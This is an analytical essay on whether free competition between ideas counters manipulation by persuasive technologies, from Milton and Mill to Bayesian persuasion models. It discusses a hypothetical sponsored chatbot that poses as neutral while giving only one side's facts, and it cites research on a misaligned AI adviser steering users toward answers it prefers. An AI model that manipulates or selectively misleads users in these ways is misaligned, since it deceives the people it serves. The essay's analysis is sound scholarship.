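# Whether the marketplace of ideas works as a remedy against manipulation by persuasive technologies

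## The argument that truth wins in open competition

The marketplace of ideas is the claim that free competition between ideas tends to make true or better ones prevail. For a century, American judges and lawyers have used it to justify protecting speech, and it often comes up in debates about censorship. People who make this claim usually add that the remedy for bad speech is counterspeech, which rebuts, corrects or warns without silencing the original speaker.

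The writers who built the argument were thinking of governments that licensed books and prosecuted dissenters. Persuasive technologies are systems designed to change what people believe or do, such as a ranked feed, a targeted advert or a chatbot that argues for a cause. They raise a different problem, manipulation, which is roughly influence that hides something from people or gets round their judgement. Stengel (2025), in *The Marketplace of Ideas Isn't Working*, argues that widespread disinformation and biased algorithms have undermined the model. Others still offer more speech as the remedy. It is hard to judge between these positions without knowing which version of the argument each refers to, because there are several and the writers behind them disagreed.

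### From Milton to the Supreme Court

In 1644 the poet John Milton wrote *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet against the English Parliament's rule that a licenser had to approve every book before it was printed. He asked who had ever known "Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter". His confidence was religious, since he thought truth second in strength only to God. He also argued, more shrewdly, that a licenser will probably ban a new truth, because prejudice and custom make it look less plausible at first than many errors. But ordinary readers have the same prejudices, so such a truth can win them over only if they are willing to reconsider it.

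Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms Milton sought as partial and restricted. He would not tolerate "popery" or open superstition. In his pamphlet against licensing, he approved of an earlier order that no text be printed unless the printer's name was registered, and he was content for the authorities to burn mischievous and libellous books after publication.

Two centuries later, in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for free discussion on the grounds that people are fallible. He wrote that whoever silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong about it. He reckoned that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging for every one who is capable. But he thought people can correct their errors through discussion and experience, as long as they keep the means of correction at hand.

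Mill called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that experience refutes. Among other examples, he said that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He was writing about persecution, so the passage does not settle how truth fares in open argument, though he added that people are no more zealous for truth than they often are for error. The one real advantage he granted truth is that people keep rediscovering it over the centuries until it reappears when circumstances allow it to survive. That is too slow to do much for a voter in the last week of a campaign.

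Mill thought that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. In his view, the "more disinterested bystander" benefits, and truth has a chance only to the extent that every side has advocates who are heard. *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas* (Moore, 2023) points out that Mill avoided the market metaphor and thought of competition as adversaries testing each other's arguments, which is closer to a courtroom than to a market.

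Mill wrote that the gravest offences in debate are to argue sophistically, to suppress facts and to misrepresent the other side. He still thought the law should not interfere, because people do these things so constantly in good faith that it is rarely possible to blame them. That excuse is harder to make for a system that an operator has tuned to persuade.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced the market comparison to this argument in 1919, when the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and several other radicals for wartime leaflets. In his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, which Justice Louis Brandeis joined, Holmes defended "free trade in ideas" and wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this an experiment, and he made an exception for speech that threatens the lawful purposes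 of the law so imminently that only an immediate check can save the country.

It is less clear what Holmes meant by truth. Blocher (2019), in *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, quotes a 1929 letter in which Holmes explained that in calling a thing true he meant only that he "can't help believing it" and was betting that most of the people whose opinions he counted couldn't either. The dissent could mean either that a belief's acceptance is evidence of its truth or that acceptance is what makes it true. On the second reading, the market cannot go wrong. If fake accounts spread a belief to a lasting majority, that belief would be true, and nobody would have grounds for complaint. Anyone who worries about manipulation therefore has to treat acceptance as evidence, which can mislead.

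The argument also came at an awkward time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Weaponized from the Beginning* describes how a generation of public relations men was then leaving war propaganda for marketing and advertising, convinced by their wartime work that information was extremely easy to manipulate.

Eight years after *Abrams*, Brandeis drew the practical conclusion that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". Lawyers came to call this the counterspeech doctrine, as the Freedom Forum's *'More Speech, Not Enforced Silence'* explains. Brandeis wrote this in a separate opinion in the case of Anita Whitney. According to the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*, she had attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party, and a California court convicted her under a law against groups that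 advocated crime or violence as a means of political change. Brandeis voted to uphold the conviction, partly because she had never argued at trial that there was no clear and present danger.

Brandeis thought the remedy depends on there being time for discussion and on citizens taking part. He called public discussion a political duty and an inert people the greatest menace to freedom. He also wrote that discussion gives "ordinarily adequate protection", which allows for exceptions.

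Milton, Mill, Holmes and Brandeis did not use the phrase "marketplace of ideas". Justice William O. Douglas used a version of it in *United States v. Rumely* (1953), where he said that a publisher "bids for the minds of men in the market place of ideas". In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), in a passage that Blocher quotes, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment exists to preserve an uninhibited marketplace "in which truth will ultimately prevail". The Court upheld federal rules in that case that made broadcasters give airtime to opposing views. The claim had grown more confident over the years. Milton had asked for a free and open encounter, Mill had relied on rediscovery, Holmes had spoken of an experiment and Brandeis of having time, while the Court said simply that truth would prevail in the end.

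### The argument in six premises

None of these writers laid the argument out in steps. Someone recommending open competition as a protection against manipulation today would need the following version of it.

1. Anyone can enter. A person with a new or unpopular idea can put it before the public at a cost they can bear.
2. Rival ideas reach the same people. Those who hear a claim also hear the case against it.
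3. People want the truth, and want it more than the comfort, company or entertainment that a falsehood may offer.
4. People judge arguments well, at least well enough that the better-supported idea gains more of them than it loses.
5. Signs of support are genuine. When an idea seems to have many independent backers, it does have them.
6. Corrections arrive in time, before people have acted on a falsehood or stopped listening.

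Therefore true ideas tend to prevail.

Strength in one premise does not make up for failure in another. If anyone in a country may publish but half the public never sees the replies, the premise about entry is satisfied but the country gains little from it. Mill's case depends on rival ideas reaching the same people. He thought there is always hope when people have to listen to both sides, and that their errors harden into prejudice when they attend to only one.

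Mill remarked that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge matters that are not self-evident. The premise about good judgement can survive this if the ninety-nine can follow the one who judges well. But then they must be able to tell who that is and how many others agree, so the argument depends more on the premise that signs of support are genuine. Mill observed that the less people trust their own judgement, the more they rely on "the world", by which they mean the party, sect, church or class they happen to meet. Someone who can fake the views of that group can change a person's beliefs without engaging with any argument. Holmes's version is even more vulnerable, because it makes acceptance the test of truth.

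The premise about timing comes from Brandeis, and it is hard to reconcile with Mill's idea of truth's advantage. Brandeis needs the correction to come before the evil does, while Mill allows that it may come a few centuries later. Both can be right because they were answering different questions, but only Brandeis's answer offers any protection to the people who hear the falsehood now.

### Three claims that people run together

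The argument concludes that true ideas tend to prevail, and hardly any careful defender of free speech believes the stronger claim that truth always wins. According to Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, the claim that truth typically prevails over falsity has pervaded free speech rhetoric since Milton, with little evidence that Milton was factually right.

A more defensible claim is that truth fares better under free competition than under censorship. This can hold even if truth loses most of the time, provided that censors would make it lose more often. Much of what Milton and Mill wrote supports only this weaker claim. Milton expected licensers to be ignorant or corrupt. Mill's point about infallibility is that a censor who errs also removes the means of finding the error.

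Recommending more speech also assumes that counterspeech repairs the harm done to people whom a manipulator has already reached. This causal claim does not follow from the comparison with censorship. Suppose that a fabricated recording persuades a hundred thousand people on the eve of a vote, and that the rebuttal reaches a tenth of them by the time the polls open. Free competition might still be the better system, if a government office with power over recordings would have suppressed more truth than falsehood over the years, but more speech would have failed as a remedy in this case.

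The American free speech group FIRE quotes a critic named Sykes, who objects to "more speech" and to the marketplace metaphor because both imply that unfettered speech will inevitably lead to truth and justice. He is right that nothing makes this inevitable, but open debate could still work better than censorship. Defenders of the marketplace make the opposite error when they show that censors make mistakes and conclude that rebuttals work.

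### What a competitive market maximises

Economists have a more radical objection, which accepts the comparison to a market but disputes what markets are good at. *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox, examines the thesis that a society will possess more truth in total if only market mechanisms regulate speech, with no government control and no private control outside the market. Refuting this comparative claim would damage the argument for open competition more than showing again that truth sometimes loses.

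Their argument starts from a result in economic theory. In a perfectly competitive market, prices move until nobody wants to buy or sell any more at those prices, and then no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Better and worse are measured only by people's own preferences, not by whether the goods are good in any other sense. A competitive food market gives people the food they want to pay for, which is healthy only if they want health and can recognise healthy food. Likewise, a competitive market in speech gives people the speech they want, which is true only if they want truth.

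Sparrow and Goodin (2001), in *The Competition of Ideas*, restate the point from Goldman's later work that an ideal market picks out the truth only among people who seek nothing else. If they also want comfort or reassurance, the market maximises a mixture of these and truth. In an invented example, with scores from 0 to 1, claim A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for comfort, and claim B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A reader who puts 40 per cent of the weight on accuracy and 60 per cent on comfort values A at 0.48 and B at 0.66, so a market that works perfectly gives that reader B, the less accurate claim. The reader switches to A only when accuracy carries more than about 54 per cent of the weight.

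Given this objection, the argument holds only if people want the truth. Holmes thought they had reason to, because truth is the only ground on which they can safely carry out their wishes. That is convincing for beliefs that people act on themselves and soon see tested, such as whether a bridge is open. It is much less convincing for beliefs about a distant war or a tax reform, where being wrong has almost no consequences for the individual. How much audiences care about accuracy is a question for experiments.

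Goldman and Cox then discuss market imperfections, which matter even if everyone does want the truth. People who buy information usually agree to the price before they know what the information is. This is common with other goods too, but buyers of speech may be unable to tell whether it was true even after they have received it, whereas someone who buys a bad melon finds out by eating it. George Akerlof's model of the used-car trade, which Goldman and Cox cite, shows where this can lead. If buyers cannot tell sound cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Careful reporting has the same weakness, because it costs more than making things up, and readers who cannot see the difference will not pay more for it.

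True information is also a public good. Once a report is published, anyone can repeat it for free, so whoever uncovered the information collects only part of its value, and a competitive market will produce too little of it.

Goldman and Cox allow for one mechanism that favours truth, the "unravelling result". If buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent, sellers have to disclose what they know about a product. The result holds only where people can check disclosures and somebody punishes lies, and they doubt that these conditions extend very far.

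The Tulane Law Review article *The Worst Test of Truth* observes that the law on mail fraud and securities assumes markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. According to the article, this is why the law regulates information more aggressively in markets than elsewhere.

But the objection defeats only the attempt to infer from the theory of competitive markets that truth will win, and Mill never made that inference. He relied on advocates arguing before a bystander, a contest that depends on rules and habits of argument that no price system supplies. Goldman and Cox themselves end by comparing the free market in speech with an adversarial system of discourse.

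### Coase and the demand for consistency

In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the economist Ronald Coase (1974) asked why educated people want government to regulate goods such as soap and housing but not speech. People assume that consumers of goods choose badly, that producers are unscrupulous and that regulators are competent, but they assume the reverse when the product is an idea. Coase attributed the difference to the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who make their living from ideas. British newspapers were similarly self-interested. They supported the BBC's broadcasting monopoly because they feared that commercial stations would compete for advertising, and the early BBC could not broadcast news before seven in the evening.

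Coase then applied the usual economic tests for regulation to the market for ideas. Regulation is the normal prescription for spillovers, the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders, and speech is far from a system in which everyone who spreads an idea receives the value of the good it does or pays compensation for the harm. Consumer ignorance is another usual reason to regulate, and the public is hardly better at weighing rival economic policies than at choosing between foods. Fraud is a third, and newspapers and politicians make plenty of misleading statements, yet people would dismiss out of hand a Federal Press Commission modelled on the agency that polices advertising. Coase concluded that, by these tests, the case for intervention is much stronger for ideas than for goods in general.

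Coase asked for a consistent view of government, though readers can easily mistake this for a call to regulate speech. People assume that officials are incompetent when the subject is speech and capable when it is goods. If officials are as incompetent as the first assumption implies, they should do less in the market for goods, and if they are as capable as the second implies, they should do more in the market for ideas. An intermediate view would mean less regulation of goods and perhaps more of ideas. Coase left the choice to his colleagues and added that the same approach need not lead to the same policy in every market.

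Mill's argument gives a reason to doubt that the markets for goods and ideas are as alike as Coase thought. If an agency wrongly bans a soap, people can still argue that the ban was a mistake, but if it wrongly bans an opinion, it may also have banned the argument that would expose the mistake. A regulator's mistake therefore does more harm when the product is speech, though this does not answer Coase's points about spillovers and ignorance, which apply whoever the regulator is.

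Coase also wrote that the public is commonly more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself, and that writers and speechmakers earn their living from controversy. A business that profits from the struggle has no incentive to end it.

### Adherents and gardens

Sparrow and Goodin doubt that ideas form a market at all. Trade needs goods that someone can own and hand over. Nobody owes the philosopher John Rawls a royalty for discussing his "original position" in their own words, and people who share an idea still have it afterwards. An idea might resemble a franchise, which the owner shares under licence, but it is unclear who owns it and what the licensee pays. It might be more like membership of a telephone network, which is worth more to each member the more people join. This comparison fits better, but it weakens the theory, because such networks tend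 towards monopoly. A belief could then spread because others hold it, whatever its merits.

Their most useful suggestion is that the market, if there is one, is a "market for adherents", in which people promoting ideas compete for believers because believers bring power. This explains how winning minds helps an idea spread, since every convert is another advocate. Promoters succeed by offering whatever attracts people, true or not, and can use disinformation campaigns against rivals, intimidation and bribes, which would be no use to someone who only sought truth. Persuasive technologies are tools for winning adherents in this competition.

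Sparrow and Goodin propose replacing the metaphor of a market with that of a garden. Ideas compete in a garden too, and a sensible gardener mostly leaves them alone, because too much interference kills everything. But a plant can fail because the soil does not suit it or because its neighbours crowd it out, so its failure is not evidence against it. Similarly, an isolated truth may look absurd in a community that already believes enough falsehoods, and a worthless idea can choke others as a weed does. Sparrow and Goodin would let a gardener shelter a promising seedling for a while or contain an invader, which they compare to public funding for science or campaigns for road safety. They were especially wary of invaders that arrive in the hundreds. They had in mind minority cultures that meet an industrial one on very unequal terms, but the description also fits a network of automated accounts.

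Sparrow and Goodin accept that calling an idea a weed presupposes a view about which ideas are true and worth having. They also accept that their garden metaphor leaves open who should decide and how dangerous it would be to let the state do so. Mill would have replied that nobody can know which ideas are weeds until they have competed. The garden metaphor still improves on the market metaphor in one respect, because it draws attention to the conditions in which ideas spread. If those conditions determine which ideas survive, a government or a platform can change them without ruling on any particular idea, for instance by requiring speakers to put a name to what they print, as Milton was willing to do in 1644.

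## Persuasion, manipulation and what more speech can answer

A printer's name on a pamphlet protects readers only if knowing who is behind it changes how they judge it, as it often does. But some influence does not depend on readers' judgement, and then the name or a good counter-argument may make little difference. Whether more speech can answer a kind of influence therefore depends on how that influence works, and philosophers argue about much the same question when they try to define manipulation.

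### Persuasion and its neighbours

On a common definition, persuasion is intentional influence on someone's attitudes or behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) focuses mostly on a narrower kind, rational persuasion, using a definition adapted from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. You rationally persuade me if you bring me to adopt an attitude only by giving me reasons for it, I adopt it because I recognise some of those reasons, and you intend all of this. Because the definition allows only reasons, a campaigner who wins people over by setting good arguments to frightening music has persuaded them in the everyday sense but has not rationally persuaded them.

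The legal scholar Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which uses actual or threatened force and is usually open, and from lying, which means saying something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Deception is broader than lying because a speaker can deceive without making a false statement. For example, an airline deceives customers if it advertises a ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that raise the price to $299.

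Experimenters usually measure persuasion by how far a message shifts an audience's average agreement. The shift can be just as large whether good reasons or a trick caused it, so a large persuasive effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition fits a lobbying firm that poses as a parents' group, but it fits open pressure badly. When Sunstein's grandmother wanted his mother to visit, she told her, "We'll probably die soon." His mother felt manipulated although she saw exactly what was going on. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway has made their own choice for a bad reason. Most people use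 the word "manipulation" more loosely, but the distinction matters for the marketplace of ideas because a person who can see the pressure can also listen to arguments against giving in to it.

Another account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) shows that this is hard to define without making it too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, the account covers little manipulation beyond subliminal adverts and hypnosis, whose powers people have almost certainly exaggerated. If it covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic pictures of the dangers of texting while driving, and even dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. He thinks manipulators use their targets' reasoning and interfere with it, so that people fail to respond properly to the reasons they have.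 It is unclear, though, whether these are the reasons a person would recognise or the ones that really bear on the choice.

Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello into false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. But nagging and peer pressure need not create any faulty belief or feeling, so in 2020 Noggle widened the account to cover pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement. He now treats all manipulation as a way of inducing mistakes. Sunstein is wary of this because manipulators can also prevent mistakes, for instance by tricking a friend out of smoking.

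Sunstein's test for manipulation is whether an influence respects people's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice". In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he called an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree and admits that no single definition covers all of it. Among his examples is a health official who warns that a risk of death will triple, when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true but framed to alarm people, and Sunstein counts it as manipulation, though not a grave case. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till to catch impulse buyers also fails the test. Words such as "respect" and "sufficiently" call for a value judgement, so two fair-minded people could apply the test to the same attack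 advert and disagree.

### The chatbot that gives only true facts

Suppose a water company pays for a chatbot to answer residents' questions before a local vote on privatising the supply. Twenty facts are relevant to the vote, ten on each side. The company sets the chatbot to use only the ten that favour privatisation, and everything it says is accurate. In one version the chatbot first tells residents that it is the company's advocate, and in the other it looks like a neutral guide to the vote.

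On the hidden-influence account, the neutral guide is manipulative and the labelled advocate is not, provided residents understand that advocates leave things out. If manipulation must literally bypass reason, neither is manipulative, because residents are weighing real reasons and drawing sensible conclusions from them. On Renzo's version of this view, however, the neutral guide is manipulative, because the company is relying on residents' good sense to lead them to a conclusion that the omitted half of the facts might have changed.

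Noggle's standards from 1996 give a stranger result. The chatbot imparts no false beliefs, but it directs all of the residents' attention to half of what matters, which seems to make the labelled advocate a manipulator too. By that standard every barrister is a manipulator, which Sunstein is willing to accept for lawyers in front of a jury. Noggle also considers the influencer's perspective. If the company's managers sincerely think the other ten facts are trivial, they are not trying to lead anyone astray, and the same conversation is no longer manipulation.

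Sunstein would probably call the neutral guide deceptive. It resembles his example of a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years while knowing that it will soon need some. The definition of manipulation he finds most useful for policy excludes lies and deception.

The accounts divide most over the labelled advocate. Mill would hardly see it as a problem, since he wanted partisans to argue their case and relied on other partisans to argue the opposite one. If residents reach the wrong conclusion after talking to it, that is because nobody gave them the other ten facts. The neutral guide is worse, because residents who think they have heard both sides have no reason to look for the side they missed.

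The working definition of manipulation, as influence that hides something from people or bypasses their judgement, combines the first two accounts. Either-or definitions like this leave unclear what the two halves have in common. This one also omits open pressure, a tolerable drawback here. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests setting the definition aside where it causes trouble and asking which feature of an influence people object to, such as secrecy, playing on a weakness or undermining self-control. That question is more useful for planning a reply, because a reply that addresses one feature may do nothing about another.

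### What is new about persuasive technology

McKenna prefers to treat AI as a persuasive technology, like radio and television, and to attribute the intentions to the people who run it. This avoids having to decide whether a machine can intend anything. But it leaves a gap because, as Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence*, systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. An operator might have an algorithm test many notifications and page layouts and keep those that hold users longest. The algorithm could settle on a method that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen it.

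Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intention, while others call unintended cases "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to them, which would cover a careless operator. This dispute matters less for the marketplace of ideas than for blame, because competition fails to correct an influence that no reply can address, whether or not anyone intended it.

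The propagandists of the First World War already knew how to frighten and flatter a mass audience, and the most obvious change since then is in scale. McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments", which works well when it offers people a fair sample of the arguments on each side. The labour of writing arguments used to limit how far anyone could skew the sample. A company with a language model can produce them in almost any quantity, and McKenna fears that a few powerful actors will decide which arguments people meet. The commentary *Believe Me* reports that elite debaters matched AI systems in one set of experiments only when the researchers held the systems to human length and speed, so volume may explain part of the systems' advantage. McKenna's worry about ownership needs updating, since anyone can now download a capable model, and control over what reaches people is probably scarcer.

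Tailoring a message may make it more effective, and it also makes it harder to answer. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users and built psychological profiles to fit messages to them. Sunstein writes only that the firm thought it could change people's political choices this way. Even if the firm was wrong, a campaign that sends each voter a different message leaves its opponents unsure what to rebut.

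Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can also answer each objection as a reader raises it, and Burtell and Woodside expect ongoing relationships with users to make chatbots more persuasive. In one way this is the discussion Mill hoped for, but a private chat has no disinterested bystanders, who he thought gain the most from a debate.

Operators can also measure which methods work as they use them. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves, and the same happened with positive posts. Advertisers have long tested their copy, but a platform can run such tests continuously on a live audience. It may then adopt a method that works even though no one, including its own staff, knows why.

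Finally, sponsors can hide better behind a chatbot than in an advert. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warns that people who treat chatbots as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to defer to them. This would matter most if advertising paid for the service, because people who ask an assistant for advice think they are getting help, whereas they know that an advert is there to sell something.

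Persuasive technology is not manipulative by definition. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) is concerned with using the same tools to counter falsehoods.

### What a rebuttal can reach

A campaign may use several techniques at once, and a reply that counters one can leave the others working. The table shows which premise of the classical argument each technique undermines.

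| Technique | Example | Premise it attacks | What a counter-argument can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open falsehood | A post gives the wrong date for an election | People judge well; corrections arrive in time | Answer it directly, if the reply reaches the same people before they act |
| Selective truth | The water company's chatbot gives ten accurate facts out of twenty | Rival ideas reach the same people | Supply the missing facts; disputing the stated ones achieves nothing |
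| Hidden motive | An apparently neutral adviser has a sponsor | People judge well, because they judge a source partly by its interests | Little by arguing with the advice; more by naming the sponsor |
| Fake crowd | One office runs hundreds of accounts that pose as local residents | Signs of support are genuine | Little by arguing with the posts; more by showing who runs the accounts |
| Design that works on habit or impulse | A feed plays the next video before the user decides whether to watch | People want the truth more than entertainment; people judge well | Very little, because the design makes no claim; at most it can prompt users to change their settings |

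Open falsehoods are the easiest case for counterspeech, and the one people usually have in mind when they recommend it. Selective truth is harder to counter. A fact-checker who goes through the chatbot's statements one by one will mark them all correct, which may even make the residents trust it more. The residents need someone arguing the other side who knows the subject well enough to notice what the chatbot leaves out.

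Answering a fake crowd's posts on their merits may help its operator, because it treats a handful of people as a real body of opinion. The Facebook experiment is a stranger case because ordinary users wrote every post in the altered feeds. A critic could object to Facebook's conduct, but there was no statement to correct.

### Can reasons answer influence that does not use them?

The last row of the table suggests a general argument against relying on counterspeech.

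1. Counterspeech works by giving people reasons to doubt a claim or to reject a course of action.
2. Reasons change what people believe or do only where the belief or action depends on how they see the reasons.
3. Some persuasive technologies produce beliefs and actions that do not depend on this.
4. Therefore counterspeech cannot correct those beliefs and actions.

The third premise needs more support than it may seem to, because what causes a belief can differ from what sustains it. Frightening music may make a voter distrust a candidate without giving her any reason to. Reading about the candidate's record a year later could still remove that distrust. The argument's conclusion follows only if the influence also leaves people unresponsive to reasons afterwards.

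For habits this is often true. Someone who believes he should put his phone down but doesn't has no false belief to correct, and further arguments would only tell him what he already thinks. Feelings are an intermediate case. Sunstein describes evidence that people's emotional reaction to an activity comes first and then guides their estimates of its risks and benefits. If so, a rebuttal may correct one estimate but leave the feeling in place, and the feeling can lead to another estimate of the same kind. Counterspeech can still work, but it may take many rounds, which makes Brandeis's condition that there be time for discussion harder to meet.

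A better reply for defenders of more speech is to challenge the first premise. Counterspeech includes warnings, which can expose a technique without disputing any claim. If an influence succeeds, in Alan Strudler's phrase, "only because the person is unaware" of how it works, then exposing it has to defeat it, more or less by definition. A resident who took a chatbot's advice because it seemed neutral loses that reason on learning that the water company pays for it. Someone who joined a cause because the neighbours had apparently joined loses that reason on learning that the neighbours do not exist.

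Few real techniques depend entirely on concealment. Guilt trips and nagging work openly, and a shopper who knows why the sweets are by the till may buy them anyway. Exposing a technique sometimes makes people aware of it without stopping it from working. For default terms that customers cannot easily see or change, such as expensive extras on a hired car, Sunstein suggests that regulators might provide information and require a one-click way to opt out. The opt-out requirement goes beyond answering manipulation with more speech.

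Exposing manipulation also depends on somebody finding out about it. A pamphleteer in 1644 could buy a rival's pamphlet, but critics today cannot read a private conversation between a chatbot and one voter. If an operator lets an algorithm find whatever works, even its engineers may be unable to describe the technique. To answer such manipulation with more speech, critics need a source of information, such as a whistleblower, researchers with access to the records or a law that compels disclosure.

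People may still lack the full truth after manipulation is exposed. Residents who learn who paid for the chatbot have reason to discount what it said, but they don't know the ten facts it left out. They need another speaker to supply those facts, and the warning helps mainly by making them willing to listen.

Warnings can also do damage. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is a philosophical paper about AI that argues very well but is not reliably truthful. Its central claim is that widespread persuasive arguments from such AI would undermine people's grounds for any belief they reach through argument. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that advocates can find a convincing argument for 90 per cent of true claims but only 30 per cent of false ones. A convincing argument should then raise her confidence to 75 per cent. If she learns that AI can produce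 one for 90 per cent of false claims as well, the same argument should leave her at 50. She is right to adjust, but a convincing argument from an honest advocate then no longer persuades her either.

Manipulators can exploit this by accusing an opponent's real supporters of being bots. A warning that names a particular chatbot and its sponsor does less collateral harm than a general warning about AI persuasion, but someone has to identify the sponsor first.

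## What a rational audience learns from competing persuaders

Economic models of persuasion assume that the audience always treats a message as evidence about whoever sent it. A reader does this when she trusts convincing arguments less after learning that AI can produce them for almost any claim. In the models, a sender chooses what information to provide, and a receiver acts on it while knowing what the sender wants. Real audiences are much less alert, so the marketplace of ideas should work better in these models than in practice. Where competition fails even in the models, teaching people to reason better will not be enough to fix it.

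### Assuming the worst

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied senders who cannot lie but can be vague or leave things out. Suppose a seller knows that his used car rates 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. He can truthfully say "at least 3" or "between 5 and 9". A sceptical buyer assumes the lowest rating each statement allows, so she takes "at least 3" to mean 3. The seller therefore does best to say "at least 7", and sellers of other cars have the same reason to reveal their cars' ratings. A self-interested seller thus reveals everything even without competitors. Goldman and Cox doubted that this unravelling result would hold very widely.

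A resident could reason the same way about the water company's chatbot. If she knows that twenty facts bear on the vote and the chatbot gives her ten, all in favour of privatisation, she should conclude, correctly, that the other ten count against it. But this works only if she knows how many facts there are and which side the chatbot is promoting.

Competition can make up for such ignorance. Milgrom and Roberts showed that if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive receiver can reach the decision she would have made with all the facts. Whenever one side's omission would lead her to the wrong decision, the other side gains by supplying the missing information. They also found that competition does not generally protect a naive receiver without that opposition.

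Some models of competing persuaders assume that the persuaders already have the facts. In practice, many persuaders also determine which facts are available to anyone, because they choose what to test, whom to poll and when to stop looking.

### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a sender who chooses what evidence to gather can gain from persuading someone who knows his aim and his method. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, the judge sees his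 choices, and the law requires him to report the full result.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the truth in every case, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 30 of each in every 100 defendants. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, at which the judge is indifferent and, the model assumes, convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100 although she knows that 70 in 100 are innocent. The prosecutor can't get more convictions, because if he flagged one more innocent defendant, the probability would fall below 0.5 and she would acquit everyone he had flagged.

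The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, requires only that her possible final beliefs average out to her initial one. They do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within that limit the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs are distributed, and he puts as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold for conviction. He loses nothing when the investigation clears 40 defendants, because she would have acquitted them anyway. In general, a sender can gain if the receiver would not already do what he wants and a small shift in her belief would not change her action.

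The investigation does not help the judge. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70 cases.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, replace the prosecutor with a misaligned AI adviser. A user answers a series of yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The adviser knows all the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. They prove that if the adviser follows its own best policy, the user can close at most half the gap between the score she would get unaided and a perfect score. If the answers to the questions are statistically independent, she gains nothing from the advice.

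The result doesn't depend on the rule that the prosecutor must report everything, though that rule seems to favor the judge. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much to investigate, learns the result in private and then decides how much of it to disclose, as long as what he discloses is verifiable.

### A defence lawyer with the same powers

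*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whatever the truth and can also order any investigation. If he were the only lawyer, he would order none, and the judge would acquit everyone.

Suppose the prosecutor keeps to his preferred investigation, which flags 60 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The defence lawyer can order a test that proves the guilt of one of the 30 and shows nothing about anyone else. The judge convicts that defendant, but only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, so their probability of guilt falls to 0.49 and she acquits them all. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant. That leaves 29 guilty among 58, so she convicts all 58. Each lawyer goes on sacrificing one case to win the rest until no doubtful cases are left.

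In the model, the lawyers choose their investigations simultaneously, so the exchange above only illustrates the logic. Each lawyer can add to what the judge learns but cannot remove what the other has provided. An outcome is therefore stable only if neither lawyer would gain by adding information at any belief the judge might reach. There are three kinds of belief to check.

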